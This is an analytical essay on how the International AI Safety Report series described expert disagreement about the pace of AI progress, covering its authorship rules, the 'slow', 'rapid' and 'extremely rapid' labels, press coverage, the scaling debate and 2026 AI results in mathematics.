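# How the International AI Safety Report represented expert disagreement on the pace of AI progress

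## What the report is and how its authors record disagreement

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its authors review published research on what such AI can do, what harm it might cause, and how developers and governments can manage the risks. The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the countries present, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support a shared scientific report. According to the UK Government's public notice about the project, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, has chaired every edition.

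Every edition has a passage on how quickly AI will improve, but the writers never settled on one answer. They described a range of possible futures, from slow progress (in 2026, a stall) to very fast progress, and did not say which was most likely, partly because experts disagree. "Experts disagree" can mean that researchers in the field are split, that the report's own contributors are split, or that a government's nominee objected to a draft. To tell these apart, a reader has to know how the report is made.

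### The editions so far

The series consists of three main reports and two short updates:

- Interim report, May 2024: Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), with 75 contributing experts, for a summit in Seoul.
- First full report, January 2025: Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), with 96 contributors, ahead of a summit in Paris.
- First Key Update, October 2025: Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025), on capabilities and what they imply for risk.
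- Second Key Update, November 2025: Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025), on safeguards and risk management.
- Second full report, February 2026: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with over 100 contributors, ahead of a summit in India.

The Key Updates exist because one report a year cannot keep up with the field. In the foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio explained that significant changes can now happen within months, sometimes weeks. The first full report, for example, covered evidence published before 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, that were well above those of any earlier model, and Bengio put a signed note about them at the front of the report.

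No further edition or Key Update seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised in June 2026, still mentions only two updates. Readers could easily mistake a UN publication for a successor. It comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body whose 40 members the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. According to the United Nations, the members elected Bengio as one of two co-chairs that March, which makes the confusion more likely. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

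### A few terms

General-purpose AI covers both models and systems. A model is the trained mathematical core, such as GPT-4, while a system is the product that developers build around one or more models, such as ChatGPT. A model is general-purpose if it can do many different kinds of task or can be adapted to do them. Many existing products meet this definition. The interim report warns readers not to confuse the term with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Its discussion of the pace of progress is therefore about how quickly a kind of technology already in use improves and, at least on the face of it, does not predict when AGI will arrive.

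Compute is the computing resources needed to train or run a model. Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute and data. According to the interim report, training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and their training datasets were growing 2.5-fold a year.

Inference-time scaling lets a trained model use more compute on each problem without changing the model itself, for instance by having it write out intermediate steps before it answers. In January 2025, when the technique was still new, the International AI Safety Report called it "inference scaling" and described it as a promising extra route to progress. A year later, the report credited it with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

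A benchmark is a standard set of test problems that researchers use to score models and compare them with each other and over time. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real-world software engineering tasks. Much of the evidence on pace comes from benchmark scores, which are easier to collect than evidence of what a model does for people at work. In the note on o3, Bengio reported that the model beat many human experts on some of the hardest tests, and that nobody outside the company yet had information about how it would do on open-ended real-world tasks.

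### Who writes, who advises and who decides

The roles come from the UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a short document of principles and procedures from February 2024. Under these procedures, the Chair appoints the writers and has the final say over the report's scope, content and wording.

The writing group drafts the report. For the 2026 edition it had over 30 members, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers and others in charge of individual chapters. They came mostly from universities, think tanks and research organisations. The Chair also picks established researchers as senior advisers to guide and support the writers. The advisers for 2026 included the economist Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research.

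Governments and international bodies, rather than the Chair, choose the Expert Advisory Panel, and each nominates one member. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated members for the interim report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, joined for the first full report. The United States had a member in 2024 and 2025 but is not on the 2026 list. Under the principles and procedures, the Panel should meet at least twice while each report is being developed and comment on drafts. It advises the Chair but cannot overrule the Chair's decisions.

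A secretariat based mainly in the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) handles the administration, which includes collating the Panel's comments and coordinating the resulting edits. The UK Government (2025) has promised to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

Governments therefore have a voice in the process but no veto over the text. In all three editions, the contributors state that the independent experts writing the report had full discretion over its content, and Bengio stressed in the 2024 foreword that the UK government had agreed to this. The UK government said that the principles drew on practice at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. But the IPCC's member governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, and the AI report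 has no similar procedure. If a passage on the pace of progress is vague, diplomatic negotiation over the wording is probably not the reason, because the writers could have been more definite if they had thought the evidence supported it.

Outside reviewers, now including AI companies, also see drafts. The organisers excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, and took input from only a very limited set of civil society groups. Bengio's closing note invited both to submit evidence for the next edition. Reviewers of the first full report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and reviewers of the second included OpenAI. Involving developers adds information about the pace of progress, since they know things about their unreleased models that outsiders do not. It also lets firms comment on a question in which they have a commercial interest.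 The writers and the Chair make the final decision on how to handle the comments.

### "Experts disagree" in the text

Most disagreement appears in the body of the reports, in the writers' own words. Under the principles and procedures, writers should state clearly where experts agree and give an objective account of disputes in the "wider expert community", including the reasons behind them. They are therefore expected to describe the state of the field rather than poll the report's contributors.

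The writers describe each edition as a synthesis of existing research and set criteria for the sources they cite. Among other things, a source should engage with the existing literature, discuss objections in good faith and be open about the limits of its method. They don't require peer review, because the field moves too fast for that. In the interim report's reference list, an asterisk marks work from an AI company and preprints where at least half the authors work for one.

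The first full International AI Safety Report describes three expert views on the risk of losing control of AI. Some experts find such an outcome implausible within the next several years, some find it likely, and some give it a modest likelihood but think it deserves attention because the harm would be so great. The passage gives a little of the reasoning behind these views but doesn't name the experts or state how many hold each one, so readers can't tell whether the field is evenly split or has only a handful of dissenters.

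Readers cannot attribute a sentence in the report to any individual who worked on it. In the 2024 and 2025 disclaimers, the publishers state that the report does not represent the views of the Chair, of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of any supporting government. In 2026 they softened this slightly to "does not necessarily represent". Contributors to the first two editions did write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and ways to reduce them, but they did not list the questions there.

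The reports also recommend no policy, and this rule shapes their passages on pace. The first two editions apply it broadly. They state that regulation will partly determine how fast AI advances, but deliberately leave out how. They mostly describe a range of technical possibilities rather than the choices of governments.

### The annex of differing views

The procedures also allow a Panel member to have a named objection recorded in the report. The Chair and secretariat first try to bring the Panel to consensus. If meetings fail to do that, the Chair decides. The Panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have that view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

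The interim report has an appendix headed "Differing views". It contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member, and none from the other 31 members. Seoighe found the report's general tone too negative and, separately, wanted future editions to cover more of AI's social impacts and the role of human rights assessments. He did not mention the pace of progress in either entry.

That silence is weak evidence of agreement, because a member whose objection leads to a redraft has nothing left to put in an annex. At least some objections were resolved this way. Seoighe said in Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* that Ireland had raised concerns about human rights in earlier drafts and that the team addressed them in later versions. There may have been similar exchanges about pace, but the published annex would not show them. Only Panel members can record an objection in the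 annex. A writer who expects progress to stall, or a senior adviser who expects it to take off, has no equivalent right under the procedures and can appear only as one of the "some experts" in the text.

The 2025 and 2026 reports seem to have dropped the annex, as their contents pages list no section for differing views. The procedures also allow footnotes, so an individual objection could still appear in one. These procedures clearly applied to the first full report, since they cover both versions of it, but their status for the second is less clear. The 2024 document called for a review before any further reports, while the UK Government notice, last updated in July 2025, still mentions the option of noting dissent. In their account of the review process, Bengio and colleagues say only that the writers and Chair consider reviewers' feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate". The one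 annex does not discuss pace, so the series conveys disagreement about it almost entirely through the adjectives and qualifiers in the main text.

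## What "slow", "rapid" and "extremely rapid" meant in the 2024 and 2025 reports

The first two editions use the labels "slow", "rapid" and "extremely rapid" for how fast general-purpose AI might improve. Bengio's interim report explains that experts often disagree about AI's risks because they expect capabilities to advance at different speeds. Yet neither edition appears to define the labels, so readers have to infer what they mean from the surrounding text.

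### No rate, benchmark or date

The interim report doesn't tie any of the three paces to a rate (say, how many points a year models gain on a fixed set of tests), a benchmark that AI would pass, or a date by which it could do a certain job. The paces appear in the executive summary and again, in almost the same words, in section 2.4, which covers progress in the coming years. The four-page glossary has no entry for any of them, though it explains terms as marginal as "cloud labs", which are biochemistry laboratories that people control remotely. It defines "capabilities" as the range of tasks AI can perform and how proficiently it performs them, so readers learn what is improving but not how to measure the improvement.

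The January 2025 report has more definitions. Section 1.3, on capabilities in the coming years, lists eleven near the start, and the report also has a glossary. Neither the list nor the glossary defines a pace of progress, such as "slow" or "rapid".

Neither report defines "slow", "rapid" or "extremely rapid" in terms of growth in compute or gains on a test, although figures for both were available. Training compute was growing roughly fourfold a year, and the 2025 International AI Safety Report describes how AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, rose from around 5% in 2021 to almost 95% three years later. The report could have defined "rapid" progress as a similar jump on some harder benchmark over the next three years.

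There was some reason to be cautious about giving a precise rate, because AI progress is hard to measure. The 2025 report noted that nobody had a comprehensive, up-to-date index of AI capabilities, and it listed how to measure progress reliably among the questions that researchers broadly agree need more work. According to the interim report, some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models on one metric and gradually on another, so the same new model could look like a large advance or a small one. These problems are less of an obstacle to giving an example of what AI might be able to do after two more years at each pace, but neither section has one.

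The time frame is also loose. The interim report refers to the "near future" and the "coming years", and the 2025 report to the "coming months and years". Both discuss AI that performs at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks, which some researchers think continued scaling could produce, but neither gives a date for it or says which pace would lead there. Both say only that if progress needs a major conceptual breakthrough, this could take "many years".

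### The middle case is "rapid"

The middle label in both editions is "rapid", and neither lists a steady case. Both also use the word for progress that had already happened. The 2024 report said capabilities were "progressing rapidly" by many metrics. The 2025 report's conclusion argued for urgent work on AI's risks partly because progress "might continue to be rapid".

"Rapid" probably means roughly the pace of recent years. If so, "slow" means progress well below that pace, and "extremely rapid" means progress much faster than it. This is an inference from how the reports use the terms, but it fits both texts better than the alternatives.

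Someone who calls the middle case "steady" would be right that the pace stays about the same, but the word also suggests a moderate pace, and the recent pace was faster than that. The interim report illustrates it by comparing the best language models of five years earlier, which could rarely write a coherent paragraph, with some models in 2024, which could hold long conversations and write short computer programs. Another five years at that pace would bring a very large change. None of the three labels describes a moderate pace, so an expert who expected AI to improve half as fast as it recently had could reasonably choose either "slow" or "rapid".

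The confusion may come from the 2026 edition, which includes a case where progress continues as before. According to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*, that edition treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically. The middle case refers explicitly to the current pace, whereas readers of the 2024 and 2025 reports had to make that connection themselves.

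### How far apart were the experts?

The interim report states, in the highlights at the start of its executive summary, that some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". This sentence comes closer than anything in the 2025 discussion of pace to showing how strongly experts held their views.

One person can consistently believe that a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome and that extremely rapid progress is possible, because "possible" is much weaker than "by far most likely". The wording therefore doesn't establish a deep split, though there may have been one.

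Two invented experts, Ana and Ben, each divide 100% among the three paces, treating a "slowdown" as the slow case. Ana has one set of numbers throughout, while Ben has two.

| | Slow | Rapid | Extremely rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Ben, version 1 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Ben, version 2 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Ana thinks a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome, but she gives extremely rapid progress a 5% chance, so she thinks it is possible. In version 1, Ben agrees with her almost completely. He would also say that extremely rapid progress is possible if asked, so the report's sentence could accurately include Ana in its first half and Ben in its second. It could do the same in version 2, where Ben thinks extremely rapid progress is likely and the two are 75 percentage points apart on it.

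A government would plan differently in these two situations. If Ana and the first Ben represent the field, it can treat a slowdown as the main expectation and take some precautions against a surprise. If Ana and the second Ben represent the field, its advisers contradict each other about what will happen, and it has no main expectation to plan around.

The word "or" also probably groups people who think extremely rapid progress is only possible with people who think it is likely. The interim report contrasts both groups with people who expect a slowdown, although someone who says only "possible" may be much closer to Ana than to the second Ben.

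Without a stated time frame, even the strongest versions of the two views can be compatible. Ana could give an 80% chance to a slowdown over the next three years and still think extremely rapid progress is likely at some point in the next twenty, once somebody finds a better method. The report says that experts disagree "even in the near future", which makes this reading less natural, but it doesn't say how many years that covers.

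Progress can also slow down and still be rapid. If annual growth in training compute fell from fourfold to threefold, most people would still call it rapid. An expert who expected a similar slowdown in capabilities progress would belong both to the group that the highlights describe as predicting a slowdown and to the group described a page or two later as predicting rapid progress.

The 2024 sentence is good evidence that experts disagreed, but it shows little about how much. The report contrasts "some experts" with "other experts", and section 2.4 describes a real argument about whether current methods have fundamental limits. The 2025 edition has no counterpart to the sentence in the key findings, the executive summary's discussion of capabilities or section 1.3. Dropping it removed the ambiguity, but also the only indication of how confident anyone was about the overall pace.

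### Possible, expected, or supported by evidence

The two editions make three kinds of claim about the range, and they are easy to run together.

Saying that experts support the possibility of each pace is a weak claim. Ana alone could make it true, because she gives all three paces some chance. Saying that experts expect each pace is a stronger claim, because it requires at least three people who each think a different pace is the most likely. Saying that the evidence supports each pace is a claim about the research, and it could be true or false whatever the experts think.

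| Claim | May 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts think each pace is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Experts expect each pace | In part: some expect a slowdown, and others may expect extremely rapid progress | Not stated: experts disagree on what to expect, but the text does not say who expects what |
| Evidence supports each pace | Not stated: the writers point to the lack of an agreed way to predict progress | Yes |

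Both executive summaries say that experts disagree on "what to expect", but then say only that experts "variously support the possibility" of slow, rapid or extremely rapid advances. "Variously" suggests that different experts favour different paces, but strictly the sentence is about what they consider possible. The highlights of the interim report give some expectations, but don't describe anyone as expecting merely rapid progress, even though, according to the same summary, several leading companies were betting that scaling would keep improving their models.

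The interim report's case for a wide range of scenarios rests mainly on the lack of an agreed way to predict the pace of progress. Both a heading in its executive summary and Section 2.4 make this point, and the heading concludes from it that a wide range of scenarios appears possible. This is a reason not to rule out any of the three paces, but it gives no positive reason to believe in any of them.

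The key findings of the 2025 report no longer attribute the range to experts and state directly that advances "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid". Section 1.3 adds that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories".

It is unclear what it means for evidence to support all three paces. If they cover every possibility, their probabilities add up to 100%, so no body of evidence can make all of them more likely at once. The claim may mean that different findings point in different directions. For example, weaknesses in AI's reasoning may point towards slow progress, and the growing use of AI in AI research towards extremely rapid progress. Or it may mean that the evidence is too thin to rule out any pace, which adds little to saying that each is possible. The first meaning seems more likely, since section 1.3 reviews findings of both kinds. On either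 meaning, the claim would still be true if the evidence favoured one pace heavily and the others only slightly.

Other parts of section 1.3 do describe how likely narrower developments are. The section states that developers could probably keep increasing the resources used in training until about 2030. It also cites statistical work on past benchmark results which suggests that sudden, large improvements are unlikely, though not impossible. It doesn't combine these judgements into one about the overall pace.

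The next sentence of section 1.3 in the 2025 report says that, to make timely decisions, policymakers "will need to account for these scenarios" and their risks. This is close to advice, although the report recommends no policies. The interim report had said only that the pace has important implications for managing risks.

The advice that policymakers account for each pace needs more support than the claim that each is possible, since governments reasonably ignore many possibilities. One justification would be that each pace has a substantial chance of occurring. Another would be that being unprepared for extremely rapid progress would do so much harm that even a small chance of it deserves attention. The 2025 report makes the second kind of argument when it describes what it calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late.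 Accounting for each pace does not mean preparing equally for each, and the report leaves policymakers to decide how much weight each should get.

### Which experts, and how many

Neither edition says how many experts held each view or who they were. The sentences that contain the three labels have no references attached.

Readers can learn a little more from the sources cited for the underlying argument about scaling. Section 2.4 of the interim report cites one work for the optimistic view, that more compute and moderate new ideas could bring AI to a broadly human level, and five for the sceptical view. The equivalent passage in the 2025 report cites one and four. These counts don't measure how many people held each view, because writers choose references to document an argument, and one paper can represent a hundred researchers or only its own authors. Someone who believes that scaling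 can eventually produce human-level AI also need not expect extremely rapid progress.

The editions also don't make clear how the writers found out what experts thought. In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio says that the writing group, the senior advisers, and other experts who helped with particular sections gave input, but not whether anyone asked them about the pace of progress. The "experts" in the text could be contributors, researchers whose papers the writers had read, or both. Even a poll of every contributor would not have shown what the field thought, because the Chair and the governments had picked the contributors for other reasons.

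### How official summaries and the press shortened the range

Most people who heard about the range probably heard a shorter version. The official web page for Bengio's interim report says that experts disagree on the "expected pace" of progress, "variously supporting the possibility" of the three speeds. This sentence combines expectation and possibility, and it leaves out the contrast between "by far most likely" and "possible or likely".

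The UK government's press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, was published on the same day and is vaguer. It omits the three labels and says that experts lack "universal agreement" on how capabilities could evolve, and that it is uncertain whether the recent pace can last. This tells readers that progress might slow down, but not that some experts thought it might become much faster. It also doesn't tell them how widespread the disagreement was, since one dissenter in a hundred would be enough to rule out universal agreement.

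Journalists then worked from the government's wording. Landi (2024) wrote in The Independent article *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says* that there was "not universal agreement" on how capabilities could evolve. The opening of Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* is almost identical to the press release. Neither article mentions "slow", "rapid" or "extremely rapid" progress.

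The 2024 summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin kept much more of the original, reproducing the sentence about a slowdown and extremely rapid progress nearly word for word. But it introduces this as a difference of opinion "between the panel members", while the interim report's sentence refers only to "some experts" and "other experts", not to the Expert Advisory Panel. The summary also says that, according to the report, advances could "soon slow to a crawl" if they depend on new breakthroughs. That phrase is not in the interim report, which says only that a necessary breakthrough could take many years.

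In January 2025, the official wording became even shorter. The UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* reduces the range to capabilities that "could advance at varying speeds". Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio was scientific director, uses the same phrase in its *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*. The phrase omits how wide the range is, and readers could take it to mean that progress will speed up and slow down over time. The intended meaning was that nobody knows which pace to expect. The official web page for Bengio's 2025 report leaves out the range of paces.

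Gilbert + Tobin again quoted the original, including the claim that opinion and evidence support each trajectory. The firm left out the next sentence, about what policymakers need to account for, so its readers did not see the report's advice to governments on handling the uncertain pace of progress.

Other accounts gave more prominence to rapid progress. Jackson (2025), in *U.K.’s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress*, wrote for the technology site TechRepublic under a headline about progress at "Breakneck Speed". The headline describes recent progress more vividly than the report does, but omits the possibility that progress might be slow over the next few years. APO, an Australian online library of policy research, lists among the report's key findings that the pace "may remain high or even accelerate", but those words come from Bengio's note on o3. The report's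 key finding on future progress was that it could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

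## The question behind the disagreement: is scaling enough?

The 2024 and 2025 reports trace the disagreement about pace to whether developers can keep improving capabilities rapidly by scaling their models and refining existing techniques. The alternative is that this approach has fundamental limits, and large advances will require unpredictable breakthroughs. The executive summary of Bengio's 2025 report makes the link most directly, attributing the disagreement to different views on the promise of further scaling.

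However, the arguments in both reports are mostly about whether scaling could produce AI that performs at a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. The answer doesn't determine how fast AI will progress, since an expert could believe that scaling will never reach human level and still expect it to bring several years of rapid progress.

### The case that scaling is enough

Researchers who are optimistic about scaling (about what it can achieve, not necessarily about the consequences) rely on three premises in the reports:

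1. Models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute and data, and this has held over very large increases.
2. Scaling has already removed many of the limits of earlier models.
3. With much more compute, moderate new ideas may be enough to remove the remaining limits.

The evidence for predictable improvement comes from scaling laws, which are equations that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. They relate a model's size, data and compute to how well it predicts the next word in a text. According to Bengio's 2025 report, these laws have held over million-fold to billion-fold increases in training compute. But they are empirical, with no mathematical guarantee that they will hold beyond the range of the data, and some rest on few observations. Still, nobody had scientifically established that the main laws were breaking down, although news reports at the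 time suggested they were.

Predicting text better is also different from being able to do a particular job. Both reports explain that average performance across many tests improves fairly predictably with scale, but specific abilities are hard to predict. For example, models above a certain size became able to add large numbers accurately when told to work step by step. Bengio's interim report also describes cases in which larger models did worse, such as being more likely to repeat the memorised ending of a well-known phrase when researchers asked for a new one. Some of these declines may reverse at still larger scales. The trend in average performance is therefore little help to a government that wants to know when AI could carry out a sophisticated cyberattack.

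Two studies cited in the 2025 report found that capabilities rise roughly with the logarithm of the compute a model uses at inference time, and the report describes a similar trend for training compute. This means that multiplying compute by the same factor always adds the same amount of capability. If compute grows fourfold a year, capability rises by a constant amount each year. If growth falls to twofold a year, the annual gain halves, because log 2 is half of log 4. So even if the relationship holds perfectly, it supports continued progress at about the same pace, and only while compute keeps multiplying. Someone who expects extremely rapid progress needs a further reason, such as faster growth in compute or better algorithms.

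GPT-2, the most advanced language model of 2019, could not always count to ten, while its successors in 2024 scored highly on university entrance exams. The optimists infer from such progress that today's limits will probably be overcome too. This is reasonable, but the limits overcome first may have been the easiest. The interim report notes that researchers still debated whether scaling had brought any progress on fundamental challenges such as causal reasoning.

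Scale also doesn't explain all the progress. The interim report gives MATH benchmark scores of 42.5% for GPT-4 and 84.3% for later work that still used GPT-4. Most of that gain presumably came from better ways of using the model. This is a problem for the view that compute alone is enough, but much less of one for the optimists in the reports, who expect developers to keep refining their techniques.

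The best example of a new idea that helped is inference-time scaling, which OpenAI used in o1, a model announced in September 2024, between the two editions. The model scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top secondary-school students, compared with 13% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

Whether o1 supports the optimists' view depends on what counts as a moderate idea. The 2025 report calls o1's technique a new type of scaling, which fits that view. But its key findings also list the technique, alongside research breakthroughs, among the things that major advances may require in addition to scaling up training, which is closer to what the sceptics had said. Neither report explains how to tell a moderate idea from a major one, so two experts could agree on what happened and still disagree about who was right.

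### The case that it is not

The sceptics' argument in the reports also has three premises:

1. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, lacks crucial components of intelligence.
2. Benchmark scores overstate what models can do.
3. Fixing this may take major conceptual breakthroughs, which are rare and unpredictable.

Sceptics think the missing components include common sense and causal reasoning, the ability to work out what causes an event rather than what tends to accompany it. They also think deep learning systems struggle to form abstractions from limited data and lack a flexible "world model", an internal representation of the world that would let them predict what happens next.

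Much of the evidence consists of mistakes that people rarely make. Both reports describe a model that learned from the sentence "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" but could fail when asked who the ninth Chancellor was. Bengio's 2025 report adds an experiment in which inserting obviously irrelevant sentences into primary-school maths problems reduced the accuracy of a preview version of o1 by 17.5%.

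AI systems were also weak at problems with many steps. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps correctly about 90% of the time and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. Two studies cited in the 2025 report found that error rates grew faster with the number of steps than a constant error rate per step would imply.

These results show that the models reasoned unreliably, but not that they couldn't reason or that deep learning never could. The interim report mentions a theoretical argument that the Transformer, the network design behind most leading models, has fundamental limits in combining steps of reasoning, but adds that the argument's practical relevance is unclear. Some researchers concluded from the maths experiments that the systems "cannot perform genuine logical reasoning", and the 2025 report describes expert opinion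 on this as mixed.

The premise about benchmarks has stronger support. Developers sometimes trained models on the test answers by accident, and models often did worse on rare or harder variants of familiar tasks. Both findings suggest that models were partly relying on memory. But benchmarks can also understate ability. The interim report points out that researchers may get poor results because they prompt a model badly or don't give it the right tools.

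The January 2025 International AI Safety Report added the qualification that memorisation in some tests doesn't rule out reasoning in others, even by the same model. It cited systems that had solved mathematics problems whose solutions were not in their training data. In the note on o3, Bengio described a breakthrough on a key test of abstract reasoning that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". This is one of the few places in the series where a named expert admits underestimating AI.

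Bengio's interim report says there have been relatively few breakthroughs in recent years and calls the Transformer, from 2017, perhaps the most significant innovation. Even a good new idea may take time to have an effect, because developers have to adapt it to their hardware and existing software. The 2025 report adds that some innovations help large models more than small ones, so researchers can miss their value in small experiments.

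The optimists can cite the same history. If AI improved so much with few breakthroughs, perhaps it doesn't need many more. And if breakthroughs are unpredictable, the sceptics can't be confident that the next one is far away. That premise supports wide uncertainty about when AI will reach human level more than a forecast of slow progress.

### Why the two views were "not necessarily incompatible"

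The interim report says the opposing views are "not necessarily incompatible". It explains that leading systems reasoned less well than most people, as the sceptics argued, but that each generation improved on the last. Researchers were also exploring ways to adapt existing models to reason more deliberately and to act autonomously. The sceptics could therefore be right about what models lacked in 2024, and the optimists could be right that developers would be able to add it by building on those models.

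o1 is roughly what such a reconciliation would look like. OpenAI addressed a weakness in reasoning that sceptics had identified, and did it with an addition to existing models. The 2025 report has no equivalent comment about compatibility in its discussion of the two sides. It ends that discussion by suggesting that the o1 method might overcome previous limitations, or provide an alternative if the returns from traditional scaling diminish.

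The strong versions of the two views still conflict. If human-level AI requires a major departure from deep learning, then scaling plus moderate new ideas will not produce it. Later surveys have asked researchers whether scaling is enough.

### Resources and AI-assisted research

Whether developers can keep scaling is a separate question from whether scaling works. An optimist about scaling could still expect progress to slow because money or electricity runs out, and a sceptic could expect compute to grow enormously with disappointing results. The interim report describes an ongoing debate about possible shortages of data, chips, energy and capital. Bengio's 2025 report gives a more confident assessment. It says that training runs using about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's are technically feasible by 2030, but that it is unclear whether the economic returns would justify the expense.

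The other question is whether AI will speed up AI research. Both editions note that researchers were already using language models to write code and select training data. The 2025 report also describes an experiment that compared AI agents with expert engineers on AI research tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours or less, but the engineers did better with eight hours or more. The report concludes that the effect on the overall pace of progress had received little study.

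The sceptics treat breakthroughs as rare, but the evidence for that comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI can also search for new ideas, the past rate of breakthroughs may be a poor guide to the future. AI could then improve extremely rapidly even if the sceptics are right that scaling alone is not enough.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

In May 2024, Bengio's interim report listed three examples of what most experts agreed AI could not yet do: perform useful robotic tasks such as housework, reliably avoid false statements, and develop "entirely novel complex ideas". The January 2025 list kept the first two but replaced the third with carrying out long projects independently, such as several days of programming or research. Both lists described the systems of the time, and the item about novel ideas is now out of date.

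One reason is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It states that any such map that meets a simple condition for being reversible near every point is reversible as a whole. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, announced the counterexample, which was found with the company's model Fable. According to Fortune (2026), mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

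In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explained why the counterexample was so surprising. The map takes three numbers to three numbers and sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversible. Anyone can check this by substituting the points into the formula, but finding the formula is much harder. For a map of this size, 1,329 coefficients in the reversibility condition have to be zero, while a generic polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find the formula. The two-dimensional case remains open.

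Results from October greatly weaken a reply that a sceptic might make, that finding a counterexample requires less understanding than proving a general theorem because a counterexample is a single object. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted only 78 counterexamples among these results. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took, on average, about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT Pro, so OpenAI did not need a huge amount of compute for each problem. In November, according to djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. djbinder now considers AI superhuman at solving open problems.

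How novel the ideas are depends partly on the definition of novelty. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described a favourite technique of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model built on Sauer's work with this technique in two solutions to very different problems, and Sauer called them "deeply creative". He also recalled the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. A strict definition that excludes new uses of existing techniques would exclude much of the best human mathematics as well as these solutions. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) referred to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, without qualifying their novelty.

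These results count most heavily against the view that high scores mainly reflect memorisation, because an open problem has no known solution to memorise. Even the Olympiad results of 2025 left some room for doubt about whether models could do research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) pointed out that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. The results on open problems also weaken the premise that deep learning can't do abstract reasoning, at least in mathematics, because these models are still neural networks.

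They give less support to the claim that scaling made the difference. OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the solutions, so outsiders can't tell how much came from larger training runs, longer reasoning, or unpublished ideas that a sceptic might call breakthroughs.

Several of the sceptics' other premises remain unresolved. Proving theorems doesn't require a system to predict how physical objects behave or work out what caused an event. It is also a poor test of whether a system can learn from limited data, because the models learned from a vast amount of mathematics. A sceptic could therefore accept the proofs and still doubt that deep learning will lead to a competent household robot.

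Reliability is the clearest case. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces a set of unsolved problems for tracking AI's abilities, describes the 2026 results as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. One success can refute the claim that AI can't do something, but it doesn't show how often AI gets things right. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it received. According to Leech and colleagues, the company had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14 by 10 October, although repairs are normal in research mathematics.

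Mathematicians can work with a system like this because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A patient who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together has no equivalent check and needs the first answer to be right. Bengio's 2025 report drew a similar distinction about training models on AI-generated data. Such training had worked well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the output, but whether it would work in fields such as medical research was unclear, because checking a result there can take months or years of experiments.

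## The four scenarios to 2030 in the 2026 report

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replaced "slow", "rapid" and "extremely rapid" with four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Unlike the old labels, each scenario includes a date (2030), a description of what AI can do by then, and a pathway that leads there.

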